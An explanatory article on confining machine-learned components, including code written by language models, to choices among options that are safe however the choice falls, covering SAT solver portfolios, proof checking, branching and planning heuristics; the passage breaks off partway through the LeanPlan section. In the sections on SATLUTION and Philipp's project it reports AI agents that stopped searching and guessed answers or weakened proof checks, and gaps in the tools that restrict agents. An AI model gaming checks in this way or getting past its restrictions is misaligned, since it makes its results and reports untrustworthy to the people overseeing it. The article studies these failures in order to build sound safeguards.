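# Restricting learned components to choices among acceptable options as a safety design

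## What it means for a model to choose only among acceptable options

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers build these networks into larger software because they often make better decisions than hand-written rules do, for instance about which data to keep in a small, fast memory or how many processors to give a task. But nobody can predict what a large network will do on every input. Testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and mathematical proofs about how large networks behave are hard to obtain.

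One way around this is to limit what the network can decide. Ordinary software lists the options, the network picks one, and the software carries it out. If every option is acceptable to the system's owner, a bad pick at worst wastes some time or money. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, make many such choices between versions of a program that all compute the same thing.

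*SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google library for building software this way. The calling program supplies a description of the situation and a set of permissible options, and a learned policy returns one of them. Google engineers used the library in a cache for online video, which stores copies and must discard something whenever it fills up. Viewers get their video whatever the cache discards, because the system can fetch it again from further away. The learned policy cut the share of requested data missing from the cache by 9.1% at peak traffic. In a flight-search service, the library chose how many parallel threads should work on each query, and average waiting time fell by 25%.

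### The guarantee

Some terms will help. The *chooser* is the learned component; it picks one option and can affect the system in no other way. The *option set*, written A(s), holds the options open to the chooser when the system is in state s. The *guarantee*, written φ, is a stated property that holds whatever the chooser picks. With π for the chooser's policy, the rule that takes it from a state to an option, the design promises this:

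For every π such that π(s) ∈ A(s) in every state s, φ holds.

Since the statement covers every π, it covers a well-trained network, an untrained one, a coin toss and an opponent who wants the system to fail. Proving that a property φ stays true throughout a run requires three facts: φ is true at the start; in any state where φ is true, A(s) contains at least one option; and from any such state, every option in A(s) leads only to states where φ is true, whatever happens by chance or in the outside world. By induction, φ then holds at every step.

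Those three facts don't involve the policy π, so nobody has to trust, interpret or verify the network. Learning affects only the quality of the result. Engineers can also retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof, but only for some kinds of proof. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions, points out that a theorem still holds after a change of model only if it covers arbitrary predictions or the new model meets every assumption the proof made about the old one.

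*Ultraconstructive Model Theory via Bounded Adversarial Finite Structures* (2026) gives an example from mathematical logic. Two neural players take turns in a logical game, each picking from a list of legal moves, and a conventional program alone decides who has won and what that proves. The paper shows that replacing hand-written players with neural ones leaves every verdict valid, even if the neural players are adversarial. The replacement may change the running time and whether the search makes progress within a fixed budget.

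A(s) must never be empty. An option can be harmless in itself and still lead to a state where every available action is bad. In a system that acts over time, the software that lists the options may therefore have to look many steps ahead. A shield does this when it blocks actions after which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

### Programs that are right however the choices fall

This reasoning appears in Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), which proposed a small programming language built from commands that each carry a condition, called a guard. A command may run only when its guard is true. If several guards are true, any one of their commands may run, and the programmer does not specify which. Dijkstra's rule is that such a construct is certain to end in a state satisfying a condition R exactly when at least one guard is true and every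 command with a true guard, taken alone, is certain to end in such a state. The commands with true guards form an option set, and the rule requires that the set not be empty and that every member be safe. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) records the simplest form of the idea, from work of 1971, in which proving something about "do this or that" means proving it for each branch.

One of Dijkstra's example programs sorts four values, q1 to q4, using three guarded commands. Each command compares two neighbours and swaps them if the left one is larger. The program stops when no guard is true, which means the values are in order. It does not specify which swap comes first. Each swap removes exactly one out-of-order pair, and four values have at most six such pairs, so the program finishes within six swaps whichever swaps are chosen.

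Computer scientists later named this kind of free choice "demonic", because the program must give a correct result even if a demon makes the choices. Apt and Olderog (2023), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, contrast it with "angelic" choice, where a program counts as correct if some sequence of choices succeeds. An angelic program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another guesses a row for each queen, and wrong guesses do not make it incorrect. The design discussed here uses only demonic choice, whereas a learned chooser in an angelic system would have to guess well for the result to be right.

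Apt and Olderog also report that Dijkstra, in a 1973 note, assumed the choices would fall in "fair random order", so that no available command would be passed over forever. A day later he called this a mistake. Proofs that a program finishes become too tricky when they rely on fairness, and he preferred commands that each bring the program closer to its end. His advice applies directly to trained networks, since a network may well never choose some option.

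Dijkstra left open who would make the choices, and allowed that a programmer might later care, "e.g. for reasons of efficiency". Abadi and Plotkin (2020) take up this possibility in *Smart Choices and the Selection Monad*, where they study languages in which a programmer writes down choices and their costs and leaves the choosing to optimisation or machine learning. Their example is binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly splitting the list and discarding the part that cannot contain the value. The choice is where to split, and each further round adds one to the cost. A policy that has learned how the values are distributed can split closer to where the value is likely to be.

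In these examples the free choices barely affect the result. *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs* (Carbin, Kim and colleagues, 2012) lets the result vary. It starts from an ordinary program and "relaxes" it, so that chosen variables may take any value that satisfies a stated condition. The relaxed program must then meet *acceptability properties*. These are integrity properties, such as not reading outside an array, and accuracy properties, which limit how far the result may differ from the original program's.

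Their first example is a search engine that shows fewer results when its server is busy. The relaxed program must keep the original limit on results if it was ten or below, and can otherwise use any limit of at least ten. Carbin and colleagues proved, in about 330 lines of machine-checked argument, that users still get the first ten results, or all of them if there are fewer than ten. Verification also helps with debugging. When a verified relaxed program breaks one of its assumptions, the original program, if it finishes, breaks an assumption too, so the relaxation did not cause the fault. The proofs cover only programs that finish, so a relaxed program could meet every property proved about it and still run forever. Proofs of finishing are left to future work.

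### What still has to be trusted

Instead of trusting the network, we have to trust the software that supplies the options, the statement of φ, and the mechanism that restricts the network to those options.

The supplier has to be right about every option, including those nobody expects the chooser to pick. This matters more when the chooser is trained, because if a faulty option scores well on whatever the chooser learns to maximise, the chooser will tend to find it and pick it often.

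Mistakes in φ are harder to notice, because the system still behaves exactly as proved. For example, Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Elementary Sorts*, state the goal of sorting as rearranging the elements of an array in ascending order by key. If φ required only that the output be in ascending order, an empty list would always satisfy it. Even the full statement doesn't specify the order of items with equal keys. Sedgewick and Wayne's sample list of students includes two Weasleys, Ginny and Ron, and a sort by last name may put either first. Temple University course notes list insertion sort and merge sort as stable, meaning that they keep tied items in their earlier order, and quicksort and heapsort as unstable. If a later step relies on that order, a φ that doesn't require it is too weak, and the chooser can break the later step without leaving its option set.

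*Tether* (2026) describes a system that enforces formal policies on language-model agents, and acknowledges that realistic policies are tedious and error-prone to write. It proposes adding a second, simpler statement of what must never happen, such as secret data reaching the agent's working text. A verifier then tries either to prove that the policy prevents this in runs of any length or to find a counterexample within a search budget. This catches mistakes in the policy, but someone still has to think of the right things to forbid.

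Enforcement can be as simple as having the chooser return a number and trusted code look up the option with that number. The system also needs a *fallback*, a trusted default for when the chooser does badly or no option passes. Golovin and colleagues require every caller of their library to name a default option, which the library returns if it detects an error such as an infinite predicted reward. Their library makes a choice in a median of about ten microseconds, and a call does not wait on the network connection. Speed is partly a matter of enforcement, because a chooser that hangs affects the system through something other than its choice.

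All three can contain errors, but they are ordinary engineering matters that can be reviewed, tested and sometimes proved correct, and they stay the same when the network changes.

### Where the options come from

How much the guarantee is worth depends on how options get into the set. Suppose the job is to sort a list of numbers.

Options are *safe by construction* when the method that produces them can produce only options that meet φ. One example is a library of sorting routines, each proved correct. The guarantee is as strong as those proofs, and the options don't need to be checked while the system runs.

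With *checked options*, any component may propose an option, and the system admits only proposals that pass a sound test. A test is sound if everything that passes it meets φ. For example, a neural network could write out the sorted list itself, and a short program could compare each number with its neighbour and confirm that the list holds the same numbers as before. For a million numbers, the order check takes 999,999 comparisons. The guarantee is as strong as it is for options safe by construction, but it depends on the short program being correct and on the list that goes out being the one that passed. A sound test may also reject good proposals, which lowers quality and sometimes leaves only the fallback.

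*Predicted-safe options* are admitted because a model forecasts that they will meet the constraints. Forecasts can be wrong, so the guarantee for every π no longer holds. At best, each option has some probability of meeting the constraints, and that probability applies while conditions resemble those the model learned from. The error rate can be higher among the options chosen than among all those admitted, because a chooser looking for the option that scores best on its objective will tend to pick options whose dangers the forecast missed.

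*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) measured the difference between testing whether a request is acceptable and forecasting it. Its experiments set seven conditions on when an AI agent may unlock something, and in one of them a separate language model judged each request. Of the six models used as judges, two approved 47.5% and 40.8% of unauthorised requests, and a third rejected 40% of legitimate ones. A guard written as ordinary code gives the same verdict whichever model makes the request. An option approved by a language model is not a checked option in the sense used here, even if the model is called a checker. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes a similar distinction, saying that a learned verifier that picks among candidate actions needs its own evidence of being right. If the verifier was trained on data from the robot's task, that evidence can come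 from comparing its scores with real outcomes on the same robot. A verifier with only general pretraining has to be used before any such comparison exists.

### Correct is not yet acceptable

An *acceptable option* is one whose consequences, including cost and side effects, the system's owner would tolerate. Correctness alone does not make an option acceptable, because even a perfect proof of a specification φ covers only the properties included in φ.

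Options that all produce correct results may not all be acceptable. Suppose a model chooses how to sort a million numbers in random order. Merge sort halves the list, sorts each half and merges the two. It needs about N log₂ N comparisons for N items, or 20 million here. For 10,000 items, the formula predicts 133 thousand comparisons, close to the measured count of 120 thousand reported in University of Pennsylvania course slides. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each back past the larger ones before it. On average an item passes half of its predecessors, so the total is about N²/4, or 250 billion. Both methods return the same list, but on a machine that makes 100 million comparisons a second, merge sort takes a fifth of a second and insertion sort about 42 minutes. Insertion sort is unacceptable if a customer is waiting for a web page.

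Removing insertion sort from the options would solve the problem, but it would also give up the algorithm's advantage on numbers that are already in order, where it needs only about a million comparisons and merge sort needs some 10 million. A chooser that could recognise such lists would therefore be useful. Choosing insertion sort reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of ten when the choice is right, but increases it by a factor of 12,500 when the choice is wrong. A *regression* is a loss like this, in which the learned choice does worse than the default it replaced.

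Another fix is to keep insertion sort but stop it after 20 million comparisons and hand the list to merge sort. This works because insertion sort only moves items around, so the interrupted list still holds every number. Sorting now takes at most about 40 million comparisons, or 0.4 seconds, whatever the chooser picks, and the time limit has become part of φ. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of bound robustness, meaning a limit on how much worse than the best possible the performance can be, even with arbitrary predictions. They stress that restricting the options does not by itself guarantee robustness, and that a fallback needs its own proof and helps only while the earlier action can be undone.

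Golovin and colleagues offer a looser constraint that limits average resource use, for example to 95% of the computing time that the default would use. The library has to learn how much each option uses, so it will sometimes exceed the limit while it learns. They say it is not meant for decisions where a single case carries high stakes, such as choosing medical treatments. The wrong drug can kill a patient even if a regulator has approved every drug on the list.

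## Solver portfolios that choose which program attacks a logic problem

Unlike sorting methods, programs that solve hard logic problems have no running-time formulas for a chooser to rely on. A bad choice among them can also waste far more time than a bad choice of sorting method.

The best-studied of these problems is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For instance, "x or not y" fails only when x is false and y is true. The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, too many to try one by one. Engineers translate many practical questions into SAT, such as whether two circuits always give the same output or whether a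 set of software packages can work together.

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, in which they guess values, follow the consequences, and add a clause ruling out the cause of any contradiction they reach. If a formula consists of parity conditions, such as "an odd number of these variables are true", this method can take exponentially many steps to show that no solution exists. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a textbook method for simultaneous equations, solves these conditions in polynomial time but can't handle any other kind. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) give this example in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* and add that in every SAT competition so far, running the fastest available solver for each formula would have beaten the winner.

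In 1976 John Rice described the general task as the algorithm selection problem, which is to decide which of several algorithms to run on a given problem so as to minimise a quantity such as expected running time. The usual approach is to test every algorithm on typical problems and always use the one with the best average. This can waste the strengths of the other algorithms, as Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) show in *SATzilla*. They ran seven solvers on thousands of competition formulas for up to 20 minutes each. Among the formulas that at least one of the seven could solve, a solver called Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the random formulas but only 13% of those from industry, while another, Eureka, solved 40% of the random formulas and 84% of those from industry.

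### Predicting which solver will be fastest

SATzilla is a portfolio, a set of solvers with a procedure for choosing among them. The solvers are its option set, and its chooser is a model that predicts how long each would take. Xu and colleagues trained several versions for the 2007 SAT Competition. The version for random formulas begins by running two solvers briefly, without any prediction. March_dl04 runs first for five seconds, which was enough to solve 47.8% of the random formulas in the researchers' collection. SAPS then runs for two seconds, which was enough to solve 28.8% of the remaining formulas. SAPS can find a satisfying assignment but can never show that there is none. These pre-solvers handle easy formulas before SATzilla spends time on analysis.

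If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla computes 48 features of it. Some are simple counts, such as the number of clauses per variable. Others come from running a solver for a second and recording how the search goes. If the computation fails or takes more than 60 seconds in total, SATzilla runs a backup solver, the one that did best in training on formulas where the same thing happened.

Otherwise SATzilla predicts a running time for each solver using ridge regression, a standard statistical method (the word has nothing to do here with losses against a default). The predicted logarithm of the time is a weighted sum, w · f, where f holds selected features and products of pairs of features. The weights come from past runs:

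w = (δI + FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀy

Each row of F describes one training formula, y holds the logarithms of the measured times, I is the identity matrix, and the constant δ = 0.001 discourages very large weights. The model uses logarithms because run times range from milliseconds to weeks. Xu and colleagues stopped training runs after 20 minutes, so they knew only a lower limit for the slowest times. They filled in those times with the model's own estimates, refitted the model and repeated until the estimates settled. They also fitted separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. SATzilla combines their predictions according to how likely the formula is to be satisfiable.

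SATzilla then runs the solver with the lowest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next on the list. Removing a solver from the portfolio can improve results, because imperfect predictions sometimes lead SATzilla to choose a bad option. The version for random formulas kept only three of the seven candidate solvers.

Suppose a portfolio has three solvers and meets two formulas, with these times in seconds:

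| Solver | Formula 1, predicted | Formula 1, true | Formula 2, predicted | Formula 2, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 3,000 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 900 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The chooser picks A both times. This saves 170 seconds compared with B on formula 1, but takes 50 times as long as B on formula 2, where a 20-minute limit would leave the user with no answer. Over both formulas the chooser needs 3,030 seconds, compared with 260 for always using B and 90 for perfect choices, so the bad prediction loses far more time than the good one saves. SATzilla's backup solver wouldn't help, since it runs only when the features are missing. The original kind of portfolio, which runs all its solvers side by side, would need 270 seconds of processor time here and can never take more than three times as long as the best of three solvers.

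An early version of SATzilla came second in two categories of the 2003 competition and third in another. In 2007, improved versions won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in a field of more than 30 solvers.

SATzilla could not enter the SAT Competition's main track today. The competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* allow pure portfolios of solvers from different groups only in the Cloud track, because the competition is meant to encourage better core methods. Its results are therefore a poor measure of how good learned selection has become. Variety has become less popular even among parallel solvers, which may run many searches at once. *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind that year's parallel winner, describes a design whose searches differ only in their random seeds and starting values.

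The case for choosing a solver per formula is still strong. Green and colleagues sorted 31,809 formulas into 189 families by origin and compared the winners of the last four competitions. Each winner was the best choice for 17% to 32% of the families. Research on selection also continues, partly to remove the need for an expert to design the features. *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* uses an agentic approach to produce them, while *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text.

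### When a wrong pick gives a wrong answer

As in the worked example, a bad pick wastes only time if every solver in the portfolio is correct. Let φ be the guarantee that any answer the system gives is right, with "unknown" always allowed. Xu and colleagues selected SATzilla's solvers for their performance in past competitions, which doesn't prove that the solvers are free of bugs. If one solver gives a wrong answer on one formula, some chooser will pick that solver for that formula, and φ fails.

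A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check, because the solver supplies its assignment and a short program can confirm that at least one alternative in each clause holds. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no assignment to check, since it is correct only if all 10³⁰ assignments fail. It is also often the answer that people rely on most, because when engineers look for a flaw in a circuit or an attack on a protocol, "unsatisfiable" means that there is none.

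Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that z3 and clasp, two widely used solvers for related logic problems, wrongly report "unsatisfiable" in some cases, as do two other solvers. A chooser trained only on running times would favour a solver that stops early and reports "unsatisfiable".

Comparing solvers with each other catches only some of these errors. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) presents results for a problem related to SAT whose conditions are weighted sums. The organisers verify every claimed solution, but when a solver answers "unsatisfiable", they check only that no other solver found a solution, and they warn readers not to rely on those answers. If a formula is so hard that only the faulty solver finishes, this comparison can't detect the error.

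### Proofs that a small program can check

The reliable way to check a solver's answer that a formula has no solution is to have the solver write down a proof. The standard format is DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". A DRAT proof lists clauses to add to the formula or delete from it, ending with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. Each added clause must pass a test showing that it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deleting a clause cannot do this, because it only removes a condition. If every added clause passes, including the empty one, the original formula has no solution.

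Philipp gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof first adds the clause "x". To test it, the checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which contradicts clause 2, so "x" follows and becomes clause 5. The proof next adds the empty clause. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which contradicts clause 4, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without clause 4, setting both variables to true would satisfy the formula, and the checker would reject the same proof because its last step would reach no contradiction.

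To check a DRAT proof, a program must search for the clauses that produce each contradiction. A second format, LRAT, lists them: "1, 2" for the first step and "5, 3, 4" for the second. An LRAT checker doesn't need to search, and is simple enough for people to prove it correct by machine. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes how a fast, unverified program can add these lists to a DRAT proof, after which a verified checker tests the result against the original formula. A bug in the unverified program may make the checker reject a valid proof, but can't make it accept an invalid one.

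Mathematicians use this method too. *Happy Ending* (2024) shows that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. Its solver wrote proofs directly in the LRAT format and sent each step to a verified checker while still searching, which added little running time and avoided storing huge proof files.

SAT competitions have required proofs in their tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* page. In 2026 every solver in the main track had to supply an assignment or a proof for each answer, and a single wrong assignment or proof disqualified the solver. The parallel track requires only assignments, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page, so the fastest solvers can still win with unchecked "unsatisfiable" answers.

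The best solver to choose depends partly on how long its proofs take to check. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) puts checking time at roughly the same as solving time, though LRAT proofs are much quicker to check. The competition allowed solvers 5,000 seconds and checking programs 45,000, and counted a formula as unsolved if checking ran out of time. Green and colleagues found a solver that, on one family of formulas, was 917 times better than the best of the four winners when they ignored checking but almost four times worse when they included it, because it quickly produced proofs that were very slow to check. A chooser trained only on solving times would pick that solver for this family.

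Checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found defects in three, including drat-trim, a well-known DRAT checker. Even verified code has parts that its correctness proof doesn't cover. Deliberate changes to an early version of Philipp's own checker showed that swapping the instructions that end the program could make it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the altered program would still pass verification. Philipp then extended the correctness proof to cover those instructions. Another solver that Philipp tested wrote valid proofs about a different problem from the one it had received, so a system has to check the proof against the user's own formula. That formula also has to translate the user's question faithfully.

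### Solvers written by language models

SATzilla chooses from a fixed list of solvers, whereas a language model that writes solver code can keep adding options, each of which may have new bugs. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which one AI agent plans changes to a solver and another edits the code. It started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles. Its best version solved 347 of the 2025 competition's formulas, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues call the winner human-designed, but according to Green and colleagues, its developers had also used language models to improve an existing solver.

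SATLUTION puts each new version through two stages of tests before measuring its speed. The first compiles the code and runs it on 115 simple formulas. The second uses harder formulas with known answers, and checks every assignment and every DRAT proof. The tests caught 11 versions that crashed on some formulas and 4 that failed the checks on answers or proofs. The agents that modify the solver also needed written rules. In a trial of 20 cycles without them, 7 cycles failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop searching early and guess "satisfiable", and others accidentally weakened the proof requirements.

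No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next formula. The system can restore the guarantee by checking the assignment or proof behind every answer it gives in use. The options that need checking are then the answers rather than the solvers, so it doesn't matter who wrote a solver or whether anyone has read its code.

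Green and colleagues relied on checking of this kind when they had an AI agent write specialist solvers for each of their 189 families, at an average cost of $37 each. One specialist recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows by counting that there are too many rooks for the rows. Including the time for checking, the best specialists were on average five times better than the best of the four competition winners for each family. The researchers also ran each family's top specialist on all the other families. Most quickly returned "unknown" when a formula didn't fit, so a wrong pick among them usually wastes little time. The checkers rejected results in seven pairings of solver and family. Six of the rejections came from a bug in the program that fills in proof details, and their only effect was to discard a correct answer. The seventh came from a real error in a solver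 for circuit-routing formulas, which lost a minus sign whenever one fell at the end of a 64-kilobyte block of text and so read "not x" as "x".

Green and colleagues report that a solver combining more than a hundred of these specialists won "the SAT track" at the 2026 competition. Under the rules, AI-generated solvers are eligible only for separate awards, so this was presumably one of those categories. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) lists a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as winner of the main track.

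Proof checking verifies only the answer. Newly written code can do anything the computer allows, including deleting files while printing a valid proof, so it has to run in isolation, with limits on time and memory. Proof checking also doesn't guarantee speed. On one family of problems, a specialist solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the established solvers because the test included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had seen none like it in training.

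In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an agent write a complete solver for formulas that also involve equations between functions. The solver was competitive and passed its correctness tests, but the language model appeared unable to produce full proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which agents adjust only the settings of an established solver and still make it faster on several classes of problem. This adds no new code, though an unusual combination of settings can still expose an old bug.

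Language models can also write the checkers. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A checker counts as correct only after established verification software accepts a proof that it is correct. Humans review the specifications, which state what a checker must establish before it accepts an answer, and the system blocks the agents that write the code from changing them. When Philipp planted defects to test these defences, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce restrictions on the agents had six gaps that let some through. Philipp then fixed the gaps.

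## Learned heuristics inside search, planning and proof

SATzilla chooses a solver once per formula and does not influence what the solver then does. A learned component can also work inside a solver, where it may make thousands of choices in one run. Programs that look for the best solution to a problem, a plan of action or a mathematical proof usually face far more possibilities than they can try, so they need a rule, called a heuristic, for deciding where to look next. A bad heuristic wastes time. It can also make the result worse, depending on how the program uses it and which property of the result matters.

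### Branching in integer programming

A mixed-integer program is the problem of finding values that maximise or minimise a weighted sum under linear constraints, where some of the values must be whole numbers. Airlines use such programs to schedule crews. For example, suppose a van can carry at most six crates and 45 units of weight. A large crate weighs 9 units and earns $8, while a small one weighs 5 units and earns $5. The problem is to find how many of each to load to earn the most.

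The standard exact method is branch and bound. It starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. The best load is then 3.75 large crates and 2.25 small ones, worth $41.25. Crates can't be split, but $41.25 is still an upper bound on the value of any whole-number load, because the linear program allows all of those loads too.

The solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem on it. Splitting on large crates gives one subproblem with at most 3 of them and another with at least 4, which excludes 3.75 but no whole number. In the first, the best load is 3 crates of each kind, worth $39. The second has an upper bound of $41, from 4 large crates and 1.8 small ones, so the solver splits it again. It discards a subproblem only when no load fits or when the subproblem's upper bound is no better than the best whole-number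 load found so far. After solving 7 linear programs, it has found a load of 5 large crates, worth $40 in total, and proved that no other load earns more. Splitting on small crates first leads to the same answer but takes 9 linear programs.

Here the chooser picks the variable to split on, and its option set is the variables with fractional values. The guarantee φ is that the final answer is optimal. It holds whichever variable the chooser picks, because every split keeps all whole-number solutions and every discard rests on a valid bound. If no variable is fractional, the subproblem is already solved and no choice is needed.

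Good choices matter because real problems can need many thousands of splits. A rule called strong branching tries every candidate, solves the two resulting linear programs, and scores the candidate by multiplying the two improvements in the bound. In the van example, splitting on large crates lowers the bound by 2.25 and 0.25, for a score of 0.56, while small crates score 0.31. Strong branching usually needs few splits, but each one takes a lot of computation.

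Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to imitate strong branching with less computation. They used 100,000 recorded decisions on randomly generated examples for each of four problem types, then compared the network with the hand-designed default rule in SCIP, an open-source solver. On the hardest set-covering problems, which require covering every item with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight, SCIP averaged 1,490 seconds with the network and 1,677 with the default rule. It solved 70 of 100 runs within an hour with the network, 65 with the default rule and none with strong branching itself. On medium-sized maximum independent set problems, the network solved 82 of 100 runs, while the default rule solved them all. Users had no proven optimum after an hour on the 18 unsolved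 runs, but the network's choices could not make SCIP report a wrong one.

The network needed a graphics processor to be competitive. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) replaced the network with simple formulas that have less than 4% as many parameters and run on an ordinary processor. On large set-covering problems, the formulas averaged 1,196 seconds, compared with 1,281 for SCIP's default and 1,515 for a network of the 2019 design on a graphics processor. Without the graphics processor, the network took 3,250 seconds. The formulas matched strong branching's choice less often than the network did (57.8% against 62.4%), but solving took less time because they made each decision faster. *BiFE* (2026) uses language models to evolve branching rules for ordinary processors.

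Most of these gains come from training and testing on the same type of problem. On a mixed test set in *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), SCIP's default hand-designed rule did best overall, ahead of the learned policy, and random choices did far worse than either.

Mistakes in some of the solver's other decisions can make its answer wrong. Solvers also add cutting planes, which are constraints that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. A model can safely choose among cuts that the solver has derived, but if it wrote its own, one bad cut could remove the best solution. Gasse and colleagues mention earlier work that also trained models to discard subproblems. A solver that discards a subproblem because of a model's forecast, without a bound to justify it, may lose the best solution and report another as optimal.

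### Planning with estimates written by language models

In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with known effects, and must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions form a domain, such as stacking blocks or moving passengers by lift. A heuristic is a function h that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a given state.

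Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristic functions as Python code. The prompt contained the domain description, the domain's smallest and largest training tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. The researchers sent the same prompt 25 times per domain and ran each heuristic on 99 training tasks, with a five-minute limit per task. They kept the heuristic that solved the most tasks, breaking ties by speed, and used no language model after that.

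They tested the winners on 90 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Many of these tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In the block-stacking domain, for example, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. The search was greedy, meaning it always continued from the state with the lowest estimate.

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved, of 720 |
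|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF, a widely used general heuristic | Python | 243 |
| Best of six general heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Trained for each domain with statistical methods | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The last result is impressive because planners written in Python run much more slowly than those in C++. Generating all the heuristics in the study cost about $7. Again, there were regressions. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF solved 10. When a much smaller version of the model wrote the heuristics, 64.5% of them crashed on every training task, and the selected ones solved 214 test tasks, fewer than FF.

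Every plan the planner returned was valid, because the planner itself works out which actions are possible in a state, what they do, and whether the goal has been reached. The heuristic affects only the order in which the planner examines states. This is true only if the heuristic can do nothing except return a number, so its code needs the same isolation as a solver written by a language model. Alternatively, a separate program can replay each finished plan and check every action.

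A valid plan can be very long. In the lift domain, DeepSeek R1's heuristic led to several plans of up to 1,500 steps, while FF never produced one longer than 800. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so length didn't count against the heuristic. For a company that pays for every step, some valid plans would be too expensive to be acceptable options.

### How one overestimate leads to a dearer plan

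Planners commonly use a search method called A* to find a lowest-cost plan. For each state s it has reached, A* adds the cost so far, g(s), to the estimated remaining cost, h(s). It continues from the state with the lowest total and stops when that state is a goal. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) states that for this to work, h must be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

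Suppose there are four states: Start, A, B and Goal. Going from Start to A costs 1, and going from A to Goal costs 2. Going from Start to B also costs 1, but going from B to Goal costs 3. The lowest-cost plan goes through A and has a total cost of 3.

With perfect estimates, h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 3, so the totals are 3 for A and 4 for B. A* continues from A, reaches Goal at a cost of 3 and stops. If the heuristic instead gives h(A) = 5, the total for A rises to 6, so A* continues from B and reaches Goal at a cost of 4. Since 4 is less than 6, A* returns the plan through B. This plan is valid but costs 4 instead of 3, and A* never examined what lies beyond A.

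An estimate that is too low does no such damage. If h is 0 everywhere, A* examines both A and B before it stops, and still returns the plan that costs 3. Until A* finishes, its queue always contains some state on a cheapest path with the correct cost so far. If h never overestimates, that state's total is at most the cost of the cheapest plan, so A* can't stop at a more expensive plan first. By the same argument, if no estimate is more than e too high, A* returns a plan that costs at most e more than the cheapest.

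Heuristics may also mark a state as a dead end by giving it an infinite estimate, and A* then discards the state. If the heuristic is wrong, the search can miss every plan and report that none exists. Any plan the search does return is valid, whatever the heuristic's estimates. To guarantee that it eventually finds a plan when one exists, the planner needs a heuristic that never marks a solvable state as a dead end. To guarantee that the plan is optimal, it needs a heuristic that never overestimates. Corrêa and colleagues show that the heuristics DeepSeek R1 wrote for two of the domains can overestimate. This was harmless in their greedy search, but A* could not be relied on to return an optimal plan with these heuristics.

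### Heuristics that cannot overestimate

Testing can't establish admissibility, which has to hold in every state of every task, including tasks far larger than any in the training set. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) presents one solution. The language model writes only a program that chooses which details of a task to keep, and conventional software then solves the simplified task exactly. Leaving out details cannot raise the minimum cost of a plan, so the resulting estimate is never too high, whichever details the program keeps. A poor choice gives low, uninformative estimates and slows the search, but A* still returns an optimal plan.

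Pereira and colleagues instead let the model write any heuristic it can prove admissible. Their system, LeanPlan, uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. The model has to prove two facts, where c(a) is the cost of an action a that leads from state s to state s′:

- h(s) = 0 in every goal state.
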